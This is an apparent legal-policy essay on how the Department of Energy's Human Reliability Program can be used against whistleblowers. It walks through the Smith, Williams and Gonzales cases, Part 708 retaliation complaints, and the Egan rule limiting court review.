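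Section 712.25 requires an employee to answer relevant and material questions fully, frankly and truthfully. She must also supply information that the Department considers pertinent, or authorize others to supply it. If she refuses, she may lose her certification, and she then has no right to an HRP hearing. Within the program, she can only ask the Manager who revoked her certification to reconsider.

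Critics can object that officials might use these questions to learn whom she spoke to about the alarm, or which colleague showed her the maintenance records. POGO reports an allegation that a contractor's manager demanded a whistleblower's name during an investigation, though this was in a program for handling employee concerns, not the HRP.

Defenders reply that officials can't certify someone who won't discuss her drinking or her finances. They can also argue that a question about her sources is neither relevant nor material to her reliability, so she may decline to answer it. That seems the better reading of the section, but she would risk her certification by relying on it, and the Manager would decide whether she was right.

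### No exclusion for protected disclosures

A protected disclosure is a report of danger, illegality or gross mismanagement for which the law forbids retaliation. The current text of Part 712 neither bars officials from treating such a disclosure as evidence of unreliability nor requires them to ask whether the employee has made one. The Department of Energy's testing rules require sites to choose people for random tests in a nondiscriminatory manner, but the supervisory review has no equivalent safeguard.

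The required training doesn't fill the gap either. Section 712.17 requires the training to cover recognizing unusual behavior and reporting concerns, but doesn't mention how to tell a safety complaint from hostility. A site could add this to its own course. The omission matters because the Department of Energy told commenters in 2004 that training would give supervisors the knowledge they needed. The Department's summary of the 253 comments on the original proposal doesn't mention reprisal, so it gives no reason for leaving out an exclusion.

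An HRP official could follow every step in Part 712 without having to consider whether the supervisor was retaliating. This is true even though, as defenders can point out, Part 712 doesn't authorize reprisal. A supervisor who knows the technician is reliable but removes her to punish her breaks the rule, which requires a reasonable belief that she is unreliable. Defenders can also correctly say that a separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 708, covers retaliation complaints by contractor employees, and that the Department need not repeat it in every other regulation.

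The separate regulation may also expire before the HRP does. Under the Department of Energy rule of May 2026, Part 708 expires after one year and Part 712 after five, unless the Department extends them. The Department chose the longer period for regulations that affect its ability to protect its personnel, facilities, materials and information. It can extend Part 708 any number of times and must invite public comment before letting it lapse, so the shorter period doesn't mean that it plans to abolish the regulation. If Part 708 did lapse while Part 712 remained, defenders could no longer argue that Part 708 makes up for the missing exclusion.

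An exclusion would be difficult to apply because some people who raise genuine concerns also behave badly. The technician may be right about the alarm and still scream at a colleague who is handling plutonium. If complaining protected her from removal altogether, an employee who expected a bad review could protect himself by filing a complaint. An exclusion that covered only the disclosure would avoid this, since the supervisor could still record the screaming.

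But such an exclusion would not settle every case, because sometimes the complaint and the conduct are the same act. When the technician refuses to enter the vault, she is both raising a safety objection and failing to follow a directive. Whether her refusal shows good or bad judgment depends on whether the alarm works, and Part 712 doesn't require anyone to test the alarm before deciding whether she is reliable.

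## What the recorded complaints show

Some employees have claimed that managers used the HRP to punish them. A contractor's employee can take such a claim to the Department of Energy under Part 708, its procedure for retaliation complaints, which dates from 1992. The Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) investigates the complaint, and one of its administrative judges may then hold a hearing.

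Two of the people who complained were Leslie Smith, who supervised a crew at the Y-12 weapons plant, and Brien Williams, a firefighter at Pantex. They worked for Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), the contractor that ran both plants. Both lost their cases, but neither judge decided whether an HRP decision had been a reprisal.

### Smith's three reports

Smith started at Y-12 in 2007. In 2017 CNS promoted her to lead a crew of union laborers who moved material to and from the areas where the plant assembles and takes apart weapon components. *In the Matter of Leslie Smith*, written by the judge who heard her case (Fine, 2021), describes three hazards she reported to her manager, Eddie Price, in 2018.

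In April Smith told Price that another supervisor had put one of her crew to work in a glovebox, a sealed case with built-in gloves that protected workers from toxic beryllium, without briefing him first. She had recently taken him off glovebox work because of problems with it. In September she told Price that a shipping container had entered the plant without a proper inventory and with fissile and non-fissile material mixed together. In December she reported that someone had taped down a forklift's kill switch, a safety device, to keep the forklift running.

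Smith said she had also told Price in April that workers had wrongly divided up a daily security check, in which staff walk around the building looking for signs that someone is trying to divert highly enriched uranium. Price denied that Smith had mentioned it, and the judge found that she had not proved it.

The way she made the April report also got her into trouble. She interrupted Price's meeting with officials from the NNSA and a federal safety board and insisted on speaking to him. CNS's personnel records describe her as agitated, and so loud in the hallway that the person running the meeting came out and asked them to move. Price and his director, Abe Mathews, planned to coach her informally, but a labor relations official recommended formal discipline, and Price gave her an oral reprimand a week after the argument. A rule that protected only the disclosure would have covered what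 she told Price about the glovebox, but not how she told him.

### An "unusually critical" review

On January 2, 2019, 29 days after the forklift report, Price completed the supervisory review for Smith's yearly HRP certification. He marked on a checklist that she was often at the center of conflict, often controlled her anger poorly, sometimes showed questionable judgment and was sometimes verbally or physically abusive. He added that she had been disciplined again that year for her anger and once for a security incident, and that she jumped to conclusions and blamed others. The comments Fine quoted do not mention the hazards she had reported.

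One psychologist began Smith's evaluation. After Smith complained about the delay in reaching a decision, William Conklin, the lead clinical psychologist at Y-12, took over. Smith later testified that she told Conklin that Price was giving false information about her as retaliation. She also testified that Conklin called the review the worst he had ever seen and said it looked "targeted". Conklin denied saying this and could not recall her accusing Price of retaliation. On March 19 he recommended that she keep her certification.

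The next day Smith complained to CNS's ethics and employee concerns office that her managers had retaliated against her, partly through the HRP review. Leslie Daugherty, who investigated for that office, interviewed fifteen people. Conklin told her that Price's earlier reviews of Smith had been "critical but constructive", while the latest was "unusually critical". But he considered it factual and did not think it was retaliation. Daugherty found some support for Smith's complaints about Mathews's management style but none for her claim of retaliation.

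Conklin's evidence supports both sides. Critics can point out that Price, a manager, reviewed an employee much more harshly after the employee had reported three hazards to him. Defenders can reply that the employee had also received a reprimand that year, which gave Price more to criticize, and that the psychologist read the harsh review and recommended certification anyway. But Conklin was judging whether the criticism was fair, and a supervisor can retaliate by listing real faults he would have overlooked in a quieter employee. No judge ever determined why Price wrote the review as he did.

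### Temporary removal and reinstatement

In late June 2019 Emmet Wade, a supervisor outside Smith's chain of command, told Conklin that Smith had behaved inappropriately four times, including by using a racial slur at work. Conklin interviewed seven of Smith's coworkers. All seven said she was difficult to work with, and three said she seemed to discriminate against African Americans. One of the seven, fellow team manager John Anderson, said he had heard her use the slur about Richard Young, a Black man who had just been given Price's old job. Smith had applied for the same job and had not received an interview.

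Conklin recommended temporary removal on July 8. When he met Smith the next day, she denied the accusations and said her coworkers disliked her because she held them accountable and because they did not respect women. On July 11, after consulting a panel on employee issues and the HRP certifying official, Conklin recommended reinstatement. He called her alleged behavior "disconcerting" but said nobody had corroborated the worst accusations and the rest did not justify revocation. The certifying official agreed.

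This outcome was more lenient than Part 712's rule on doubt would suggest, since Conklin recommended reinstatement within three days even though he wrote that he had concerns about Smith. In both March and July, the HRP psychologist decided in her favor after her supervisor or her coworkers had accused her of serious faults. One psychologist's decisions can't show how others would have acted, but they support the defenders' claim that the medical staff can be a real check on a hostile review.

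### The dismissal

The alleged slur came up again in a separate investigation, this one disciplinary. On July 9 Lee Irons, a laborer, complained to Daugherty that Smith singled him out and belittled him in front of others. Daugherty investigated with Angela Miller, a labor relations specialist. When they asked Anderson whether Smith had mistreated anyone else, he repeated his account of the slur and gave them an email about it that he had written to himself in May. Mike Lyke, a supervisor whom Conklin had not interviewed, said Smith had made the same remark to him on the same morning. Anderson's officemate, Daniel Olson, did not remember hearing the slur but thought Smith had probably said it.

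CNS put Smith on paid leave on July 19, eight days after Conklin recommended reinstating her. Diane Grooms, the head of human resources, concluded from the three men's accounts that the accusation was true, and CNS dismissed Smith on September 12.

The two investigations probably ended differently because of Lyke's account and because they had different purposes. Conklin was deciding whether Smith was fit for HRP duties, while Miller and Daugherty were deciding whether she had broken the company's code of conduct. Whatever CNS's motives were, the ordinary disciplinary process did Smith far more harm than the HRP did, and a contractor that wants to get rid of an employee can do so without the HRP.

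### The judge's reasons

Smith filed her Part 708 complaint on November 20, 2019, alleging five acts of retaliation. Fine dismissed four of the claims before the hearing because she had filed them too late, and his final decision does not name them. He heard only the fifth, about her firing. The deadline was 90 days, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of John Smallman* (2018). Ninety days before Smith's complaint was August 22, more than seven months after Price's review and six weeks after Smith's temporary removal. Unless some exception applied, she was too late to challenge either.

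She had complained to CNS's own ethics office 77 days after the review, but she did not file a Part 708 complaint until eight months later. An employee who waits for the company to deal with a complaint can therefore lose the chance to take it to the Department.

The hearing lasted three days, with seventeen witnesses. The judge found that Smith had made five protected disclosures, but only one counted toward her case against the dismissal.

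| Date | Protected disclosure | Why it did or did not count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Glovebox work without a briefing | Too long before the dismissal |
| September 2018 | Mixed material in a shipping container | Too long before the dismissal |
| December 2018 | Taped kill switch on a forklift | Recent enough, but no proof that Grooms or her advisers knew |
| March 2019 | Retaliation by her managers | Recent enough, and Daugherty knew |
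| April 2019 | A second case of mislabeled material | Recent enough, but no proof that Grooms or her advisers knew |

As far as the evidence showed, Grooms did not know about any of the disclosures. But Daugherty had handled Smith's March complaint and then helped run the investigation Grooms relied on, so the judge treated Grooms as if she had known about that complaint. The dismissal came six months later, soon enough for him to infer that the complaint had contributed to it. Smith passed the first stage because she had complained about retaliation. Her reports of physical hazards would not have been enough, because she could not connect them to the person who dismissed her.

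Smith also claimed that she had told Conklin about the retaliation twice, in March and in July. She couldn't recall exactly what she had said in March, and Conklin couldn't recall any such accusation, so the judge found the March claim unproven. He found her July remarks about "vicious rumors" too vague to qualify. An employee might reasonably use the psychologist's interview to explain why her supervisor has turned against her, but Smith's experience suggests also putting the explanation in writing.

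CNS still won because it proved, to the high standard Part 708 sets for employers, that it would have dismissed Smith even if she had never complained. Fine thought there was room to doubt Anderson and Lyke, but he also had doubts about Smith. He asked what the officials at CNS had believed, so he did not have to decide whom to believe himself. He found no evidence that the officials shared his doubts about the two men. He also found no sign that Daugherty had a motive to retaliate, and Smith had not suggested one.

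CNS showed that it had dismissed three other employees for using the same slur and four who denied their coworkers' accusations. Smith named an employee who had kept a job at Y-12 in 2012 after circulating an email full of slurs, but a previous contractor had decided to keep that employee. The judge denied Smith's complaint in February 2021.

The judge's reasoning is sound, but it covered only the dismissal, which was not Price's decision. Smith would have had a better case on knowledge and timing against the supervisory review. Price knew about her reports and wrote the review within a month of the last one, and OHA has accepted gaps of up to nine months. CNS would still have had good answers, since Smith had received a reprimand that year and had kept her certification. Because the complaint came so late, nobody had to weigh these arguments.

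### The appeal

Smith appealed to OHA's director, Poli Marmolejos. She argued that the judge should have examined the motives of Miller and of CNS's chief executive rather than Daugherty's, and that the evidence cleared her of using the slur. She relied heavily on Conklin, who could not corroborate the accusation, and on Olson, who had not heard the slur although he was in the room.

The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Leslie Smith* (2021) records that Marmolejos rejected these arguments on April 1. He wrote that Daugherty's motives mattered because Smith had made her disclosure to Daugherty, who then helped uncover the information that led to the dismissal. He added that Conklin had finished before Lyke came forward, and that failing to confirm an accusation does not disprove it. By then, Olson had testified that he heard Smith mumble something and that Anderson told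 him right afterward what she had said. Marmolejos would overturn a judge's factual finding only if it was clearly wrong.

Conklin's recommendation allowed Smith to return to HRP duties, but it did not stop CNS from investigating the same accusation again and reaching the opposite conclusion.

### A day's unpaid leave and a long removal

Brien Williams's dispute with CNS began over face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. CNS had excused him from its vaccination requirement but told him to keep wearing a mask at work. He refused on January 17, 2022, citing his religion, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Brien Williams* (2022). CNS turned down his request for a religious exemption two days later. When he did not come to work on January 31, Robert Napp, an assistant fire chief, put him on unpaid leave for the day. The HRP management official then temporarily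 removed him from the program because of the leave.

A psychologist saw Williams on February 7 and recommended that he stay out of the HRP for a period of observation, to make sure he met his supervisor's expectations. In mid-March CNS dropped the mask requirement and Williams returned to work, still without his certification. On May 11 a second psychologist recommended restoring it. Napp objected because, by CNS's account, Williams had "continued to refuse to comply with the mask policy", although that policy had ended two months earlier. Napp withdrew his objection in August and Williams regained his certification, more than six months after the day of unpaid leave.

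Defenders can fairly say that a firefighter at a nuclear weapons plant must follow safety instructions. The regulation lists failure to comply with work directives and repeated absence as concerns, so officials had a reason to remove Williams in January. That reason was much weaker by May. The first psychologist had recommended observing Williams to see whether he would comply, but the mask rule was no longer in effect.

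Williams's case also shows how much influence a supervisor can have after the initial removal. Napp had disciplined Williams for staying away from work, and Napp's objection seems to have kept Williams out of the program for about three months after a psychologist recommended his return. The certifying official makes the decision, but has no deadline and can wait until the supervisor is satisfied.

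Williams alleged eleven acts of retaliation, three of which concerned the HRP: his removal from the program, the length of that removal and the first psychologist's behavior. He said the psychologist had yelled at him for adjusting his mask, while CNS said the psychologist had repeatedly told Williams to cover his nose. CNS argued that it had followed its standard procedures on removal and reinstatement, and that rudeness, even if it had happened, would not count as retaliation under Part 708.

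The judge, Phillip Harmonick, ruled for CNS without a hearing and did not have to settle any of this, because Williams had not done anything that Part 708 protects. To be protected for refusing to take part in a practice, an employee must first ask the employer to correct the violation of a health or safety law or remove the danger. Williams did not object on those grounds until February 2, sixteen days after he refused.

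In that objection he claimed that a federal law on emergency medical products gave him the right to refuse a mask. Harmonick found the belief unreasonable because the law places duties on the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not on private employers. Williams's lawyer had also written that masks could harm wearers, but did not say what the harm was or how likely.

The order of events would matter just as much in a stronger case. Part 708 may protect the technician's refusal to enter the vault, but only if she first asks her supervisor to repair the alarm. If she refuses first and explains later, her report about the alarm could still qualify as a protected disclosure. Harmonick noted that an employee who reports being in danger because safety equipment doesn't work would be making such a disclosure.

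### Complaints that fail for other reasons

Employees whose cases had no apparent connection to the HRP have also lost claims because of the deadline. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed five of the acts alleged by John Smallman, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, because he had complained too late. The office's *In the Matter of Krisna Johnson* (2022) records that a judge dismissed several of Johnson's allegations in a Savannah River Site case for the same reason. The deadline is a particular problem for HRP members because a temporary removal can last longer than 90 days. An employee who waits for the outcome may be too late to challenge the decision to remove her.

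Some employees win appeals on procedural issues. *Whistleblower Cases*, a list of decisions from the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA), includes appeals by Ronald Walli in 2017 and Michelle Bryant in 2018. Timeliness was an issue in both. OHA granted both appeals, which apparently allowed the complaints to continue. The rulings did not establish that an employer had retaliated.

Erik DeBenedictis, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, claimed that managers had used a security process other than the HRP against him. They had referred him to a program for security incidents over an allegation that he kept export-controlled documents on his home computer. He told a vice president that the referral was meant to intimidate him or obtain his intellectual property. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Summary of Decisions* (2020) reports that the judge denied his complaint because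 he had not shown that he reasonably believed the referral was arbitrary. An employee who says that an HRP removal was an abuse of authority could face the same difficulty, since a supervisor can nearly always cite some real conduct.

Complainants often lose Part 708 cases of all kinds. *Decision and Order*, a later list from the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA), includes unsuccessful appeals by Jon Sharpe, Dalena Tripplet and Richard Starr. The losses by Smith and Williams therefore don't suggest that OHA is especially unsympathetic to complaints about the HRP.

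### What the cases leave out

Few whistleblower complaints reach DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA). The *Office of Hearings and Appeals Annual Report 2020* (2021) counts 6 to 14 whistleblowers a year from fiscal 2016 to 2020, 59 in total. These figures cover contractor employees throughout the Department, and OHA does not separate complaints about the HRP from the rest. Complainants other than Smith and Williams may therefore have alleged that an HRP removal was a reprisal.

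Hearings on HRP revocations also seem to be rare. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals received 71 cases about clearances and HRP eligibility in fiscal 2020, and apparently only one came from the HRP or the NRC. The total was unusually low because the pandemic had stopped referrals for several months, but one case is still very few for a program with more than 9,000 members. Officials may seldom revoke certifications, or people may seldom contest the revocations.

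Settlements probably distort the record as well. A contractor that expects to lose has a strong reason to settle before the hearing, and then no judge decides whether it retaliated. If the strongest complaints settle most often, the published decisions will make employees' claims look weaker than they are. But a settlement does not prove reprisal, because a contractor may also settle a weak complaint to avoid the higher cost of a hearing.

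The record is least informative about people who never complain. An employee may decide that a few weeks away from HRP duties is not worth a legal fight, or may fear that a complaint would lead to a worse supervisory review the next year. Suppose OHA receives four justified complaints a year about HRP removals. If half of the employees removed in reprisal complain, there are 8 such removals a year, but if only one in fifty complains, there are 200. A small number of complaints is therefore consistent with both a fair program and a badly frightened workforce.

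The defenders also lack the figures to show that reprisal is rare. They would need to know how many temporary removals happen each year and how many of them the employees consider justified. OHA can't supply those numbers, because an employee can ask for an HRP hearing only after a revocation. When a supervisor removes someone and officials later reinstate her, there is usually no public record. Smith's removal in July 2019 is known only because CNS dismissed her two months later and she challenged the dismissal.

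## What an employee can do after a removal made in reprisal

Suppose the technician's supervisor removes her from HRP duties because she keeps reporting the broken radiation alarm. She can defend her reliability inside the program, file a retaliation complaint under Part 708, or try to sue. Her options depend mostly on who made the decision, because she has quite different rights against the contractor's staff and the federal Manager. The contractor's staff can remove her temporarily, but only the Manager can revoke her certification.

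### While the removal lasts

A hostile supervisor can bring about a temporary removal more easily than any other HRP decision, and it is the hardest to challenge within the program. The current Department of Energy rule does not limit how long the removal can last or set deadlines for the officials who handle it. Even after the employee completes a step they required, such as treatment, the Manager can take any amount of time to reinstate her or revoke her certification.

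Defenders of the open-ended period can fairly argue that treatment may take months, and that a fixed limit could push the Manager into revoking a certification the employee would have kept with more time. That helps an employee who is ill, but not one who has no condition to treat and is waiting for someone to ask whether her supervisor told the truth.

She has no right to a hearing during this time. She can write to the certifying official, who works for the government, not the contractor, but Part 712 doesn't require that official to reply.

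A long removal can run past the date when an employee's yearly certification is due. She can then return only after completing any outstanding parts of the yearly evaluation, including the supervisory review. The supervisor who removed her will write that review unless the site assigns it to someone else.

A removed employee's pay is only partly protected, because her employer could move her to a job with a lower rate and attribute the pay cut to the new job rather than the removal. Part 712 gives her no procedure for challenging that.

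### The hearing after a revocation

If the Manager revokes an employee's certification, the employee has 20 working days to choose between reconsideration and a hearing. If she does nothing, the revocation becomes final. To request reconsideration, she sends the Manager a response to the information behind the revocation. The Manager must answer within 20 working days, and that answer is the Department's final decision. An employee who chooses reconsideration therefore gives up her hearing and relies on the official who revoked her certification.

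If she requests a hearing, the Manager forwards the request to OHA, whose director appoints an administrative judge with a Q access authorization. She may bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and, as far as national security permits, cross-examine anyone who has made a statement about her. This is her first formal chance to question her supervisor about the alarm. Witnesses testify under oath, and the judge can issue subpoenas. A lawyer for the Department also takes part and must help bring out the facts both for and against her.

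Under section 712.22, the employee must present evidence that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances warrant recertification. Part 712 defines neither phrase. US appeals courts call a finding clearly erroneous when they are firmly convinced that it is a mistake; mere disagreement is not enough. If OHA's judges use the phrase the same way, a judge who would have let her keep her certification may still have to uphold the revocation. The judge must also resolve any remaining doubt against her.

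Suppose the Manager's report states that an employee shouted at a colleague and refused an order to enter the vault. At the hearing, she proves that her supervisor wrote up both events to punish her. If both events happened, the judge could still decide that they raise a doubt about her reliability. Proof of the supervisor's motive would help her more if the only evidence against her were the supervisor's word. She could argue that a reprisal is an extraordinary circumstance. That reading seems sensible, but Part 712 gives no examples that would support it or rule it out.

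The judge may not consider evidence that the technician has rehabilitated or reformed since the Manager's decision. This rule fits a hearing about whether the Manager was wrong at the time, but it is harsh on someone who stopped drinking the week after a revocation. It could also hurt a victim of reprisal. If months of conflict with her supervisor had made the technician depressed, and the Manager revoked her certification because of the depression, her recovery after that decision would not count. Treatment during the temporary removal would count because it came before the decision.

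The judge should issue a decision within 30 days of receiving the transcript or closing the record, whichever is later. The losing side, either the employee or the Manager, then has 20 working days to ask the responsible Under Secretary, one of the Department's most senior officials, for a review. The Under Secretary considers only the evidence that was before the judge, so the employee can't add a maintenance log she forgot to submit at the hearing. If the Under Secretary restores her certification, the employee must still complete any overdue parts of the yearly evaluation before she returns to her duties.

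### A retaliation complaint under Part 708

A Part 708 complaint deals with the reprisal directly. The Department of Energy's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, the text of Part 708 before a 2019 revision, defines retaliation as a negative employment action, including threats, intimidation and coercion, that a contractor takes because of an employee's protected conduct. A temporary removal that a contractor's supervisor starts in reprisal could qualify. A revocation fits this definition less easily because the Manager who orders it is a federal official. The technician would probably have to complain about what the contractor did to cause the revocation, such as submitting a false notice or a slanted case chronology.

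Part 708 protects an employee only if she took her information to her employer, a contractor above it, a Department official, a member of Congress, or another government official responsible for overseeing the site. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. She must also reasonably believe that the information reveals a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger, or fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. She loses the protection if she improperly discloses classified information in the process.

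An employee has 90 days to file a complaint from when she knew or should have known of the retaliation. For a temporary removal, that period probably starts no later than the written notice. Filing a formal grievance under the company's grievance and arbitration procedure pauses the 90-day period until the procedure ends, or for 150 days if the grievance is still undecided by then. She has to use any such procedure that applies before OHA will take her complaint.

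If an employee files a grievance 30 days after the notice and gets no response, the time limit for her complaint is paused for 150 days. It then resumes with 60 days left, so her last day to file is the 240th after the notice. Other internal complaints may not pause the time limit. Leslie Smith complained to her company's ethics office, but her late claims were still considered late. An official may accept a late complaint for a good reason, but doesn't have to.

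The complaint goes to the head of the Department's field office, or to headquarters if headquarters manages the contract. The head of the field office may well also be the HRP Manager, since both titles refer to the senior federal official at a site. The official can dismiss a complaint that is late or plainly without merit, but the employee can appeal the dismissal to OHA's director. She can't keep her identity confidential, since her employer receives a copy of the complaint and it becomes a public document.

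OHA then investigates. The investigator can inspect the site and its records, interview other employees and take sworn statements. Employees used to be able to skip the investigation and go straight to a hearing, but the Department of Energy's *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) made it compulsory. The Department had found that employees who skipped it in the hope of a quicker decision were usually at a disadvantage, especially without a lawyer. The same revision lets an investigator refer a complaint for early dismissal if nobody disputes the facts and the claim is wholly without merit.

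The deadlines are stricter for employees than for officials. An employee who files one day after the 90-day deadline can lose her claim, but if the Department misses its own deadlines, neither party can have the decision overturned for that reason. This is defensible because otherwise a contractor could escape a ruling against it merely because the judge was slow. But an employee on temporary removal also has no remedy for the delay.

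At the hearing, the employee must show that she probably made a protected disclosure and that it probably contributed to the contractor's action. The disclosure need not have been the main reason. If she succeeds, the contractor must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

| | HRP hearing | Part 708 complaint |
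|---|---|---|
| What she is challenging | The Manager's revocation | The contractor's retaliation |
| Time to start | 20 working days | 90 days |
| What she must show | Clear error or extraordinary circumstances | That a protected disclosure probably contributed |
| What the other side must prove | Nothing specified | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
| Who benefits from doubt | The Department | Mostly the employee, once she has proved her part |

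OHA's judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same facts. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the technician behaved so badly that any contractor would have removed her. She would win a Part 708 case if she had proved her part of it, because 60 percent falls short of clear and convincing evidence. In an HRP hearing, that much doubt about her would be far more than enough to uphold a revocation.

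### What winning would restore

A judge who rules for an employee under Part 708 can order the contractor to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and legal costs, and provide other relief needed to undo the retaliation. The regulation does not specify whether that relief can include restoring her HRP certification, and the answer may be different for a removal than for a revocation.

An employee who has been temporarily removed can plausibly argue that a judge could order the contractor to end the removal, because the contractor's HRP management official can do so after concluding that she still meets the requirements. But the official has to reach that conclusion honestly, and a finding that her supervisor retaliated does not establish that the employee is fit for the work. A judge might more safely order the contractor to repeat the evaluation without that supervisor.

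A revocation would be harder to undo. Part 712 has its own sequence of officials who can reverse one, and a judge in a Part 708 case is not among them. An employee could probably win back her wages and job but still be unable to enter the vault. If all her duties are HRP duties, reinstatement without certification may mean other work or very little work.

A Department of Labor program and the federal contracting rules offer whistleblowers other remedies, but an employee generally can't pursue one of those and Part 708 over the same facts, so she has to choose carefully. The only person who commented on the 2019 revision was concerned that it did not highlight the protections in federal statutes and Department of Labor regulations. The Department of Energy replied that OHA does not run those programs and should not impose requirements about them. Employees therefore have to find out for themselves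 which remedies they may be giving up.

### Why courts rarely review HRP decisions

The main obstacle to a lawsuit is the Egan rule, which generally prevents outside bodies from reviewing the merits of security clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had denied a civilian employee a clearance because of his criminal record. He took his case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, but the Supreme Court held that the Board could not review the denial. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and the Court left such predictions to officials experienced in protecting secrets, unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

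HRP certification isn't a clearance, so it was not obvious that the rule would apply. Ronnie Foote applied for a job that required certification, and the Department refused to certify him. He sued under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, claiming that Daniel Seagrave, the psychologist who evaluated him, had recommended against him because of his race. In *Foote v. Moniz* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected his case in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, without deciding whether the accusation was true.

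Kavanaugh reasoned that certification, like a clearance, is an attempt to predict how someone will behave. The HRP also rests partly on the same executive order as the clearance in *Egan*, and its members need the Department's highest clearance. He concluded that the rule protects Seagrave's judgment because the Department had trained him and assigned him to do these evaluations. An employee who believes a psychologist was biased therefore can't avoid the rule by suing over the evaluation instead of the final decision.

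In *Sanchez v. Department of Energy* (2017), the federal appeals court for New Mexico and several other states extended the rule to revocations. Judge Morgan Christen wrote in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (2026) that the *Sanchez* court treated the Department's revocation of an HRP certification as a security clearance decision that courts may not review. *Sanchez* governs lawsuits from Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories.

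An official accused of acting out of prejudice or revenge will nearly always give a security reason. To find that the reason was a pretext, a jury would usually have to decide whether it was a good one, and *Egan* reserves that judgment for the agency. This weakens the objection that a jury could judge the official's motive without predicting anything about the employee. The courts' position is consistent, but it harms employees whose accusations are true.

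Kavanaugh's question about Seagrave may leave room for a challenge. The rule protects judgments by people whom the agency has trained and authorized to make them, and a crew supervisor is not a security specialist. A lawyer could also argue that a supervisor who knowingly makes a false report isn't making a protected judgment. The government would answer that Part 712 trains supervisors to recognize unreliable behavior and authorizes them to remove people for it. *Foote* concerned a psychologist, so it did not settle how the rule applies to supervisors.

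### Roman Gonzales's case

Gonzales's case reached a jury because his employer had relied on a different certificate to dismiss him. In 2005 he became a guard at the Idaho National Laboratory, which stores spent nuclear fuel. Battelle Energy Alliance, the contractor that ran the laboratory, knew that he took prescription painkillers for an old back injury. When his doctor raised the dose in 2014, Gonzales reported the change, as the rules required. Battelle let him keep working as long as he took no medication within eight hours of a shift.

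The Department brought the laboratory's guards into the HRP in 2015, and the site's medical director, who knew Gonzales took opiates, approved his certification. Gonzales remained certified through 2017, and nobody raised a concern about his work. Then federal drug tests began to cover the opiates he was taking, and Battelle hired a new program doctor. Gonzales tested positive in December 2017 and February 2018. The new doctor recorded both results as negative because Gonzales had a legitimate medical explanation.

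In June 2018, the same doctor told Battelle's HRP team that long-term use of narcotics was not allowed, although Gonzales's medication had not changed since 2014. A licensed clinical social worker interviewed Gonzales for the psychological part of his certification and concluded that he was not reliable. (The current text of Part 712 requires a psychologist to conduct this interview.) Battelle temporarily removed him from the HRP and moved him to a lower-paid job in the office that issues badges.

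Battelle reported the removal to the Department and said that Gonzales would be evaluated for substance abuse, supervised by the designated psychologist. It never sent him for the evaluation or submitted his case to the Department for a final decision. He was off his HRP duties, but no federal official had ruled on his reliability, and he had no revocation to contest at a hearing.

In November 2018, Battelle revoked the other certificate its guards needed, a fitness-for-duty certificate under 10 CFR Part 1046. Around the same time, a coworker told Gonzales that managers were describing him to colleagues as an "opioid abuser". He emailed a complaint to management and human resources. Soon afterward, Battelle notified him that he would lose his job unless he found another position at the company within thirty days. He couldn't find one, and Battelle dismissed him in January 2019.

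Gonzales sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids discrimination against disabled people and retaliation against those who complain of it. After a five-day trial in August 2024, the jury found that Battelle had retaliated against him and had discriminated against him because it regarded him as disabled. The jury rejected his claims that Battelle had discriminated against him because of his race, unlawfully disclosed his medical information and refused him a reasonable accommodation.

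Battelle appealed, arguing that the Egan rule should have kept the case from the jury because the guards protected nuclear material and their fitness was therefore a matter of national security. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed in April 2026. Christen explained that Part 1046 tests whether a guard can physically and mentally do the job. It covers sight, hearing and conditions such as back injuries, and requires a half-mile run within 4 minutes 40 seconds. It also expressly requires employers to follow the disabilities act, which courts enforce. She relied on *Hale v. Johnson* (2016), in which another appeals court reviewed the dismissal of a nuclear plant guard who failed a test to renew his medical clearance.

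Battelle also argued that the two certificates overlap too much to treat differently. It had a point, because the same doctor had raised the same concern about the same drugs under both. Christen answered that certificates can share components and still serve different purposes, which is correct as a reading of the regulations. In practice, though, a jury may be able to review a contractor's opinion of an employee's health if it appears in the file for one certificate, but not if it leads to revocation of the other.

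The court went further and rejected Battelle's premise that *Egan* protects a contractor's temporary removal. Christen noted that the Department alone decides whether to revoke, and that Battelle had never asked it to decide. She distinguished an older case, *Beattie v. Boeing*, in which the Air Force had expressly delegated its clearance decisions to a contractor. This part of the opinion could matter most to the technician. But Battelle had based the dismissal on the fitness certificate, so another court might treat the remarks about HRP removals as unnecessary to the result. The remarks carry the most weight in the western states, which include California, Nevada and Idaho. Other appeals courts cover Y-12 in Tennessee and Pantex in Texas.

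If the reasoning holds, an employee whose contractor leaves her on temporary removal and never sends her case to the Department may be able to sue but can't get a hearing. If the contractor follows the rules and the Manager revokes her certification, she gets a hearing but probably can't sue over the revocation. A contractor could conclude that the safest way to get rid of an employee is to have the Manager revoke her certification.

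Many whistleblowers would also find it hard to repeat Gonzales's success. He had complained about how his employer treated him over his medication, and the disabilities act covers that. The technician's complaint is about an alarm, so she would need another law to sue under. If her managers had treated her as mentally ill, though, she might claim, as Gonzales did, that they had regarded her as disabled. Her case could also take years, as nearly eight passed between Gonzales's removal and the appeal court's ruling.

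### Laws on psychiatric tests and clearances

Federal employees, a small minority of HRP members, have a protection that contractor employees lack. Under Section 2302 of Title 5 of the United States Code, managers may not order psychiatric testing or examination to punish them for whistleblowing. A federal employee could hardly call the yearly interview a reprisal, since every member has one, but she would have a better claim if her manager referred her for an extra evaluation a week after she complained. Even so, the Egan rule would probably stop the Merit Systems Protection Board from reviewing any loss of certification that followed.

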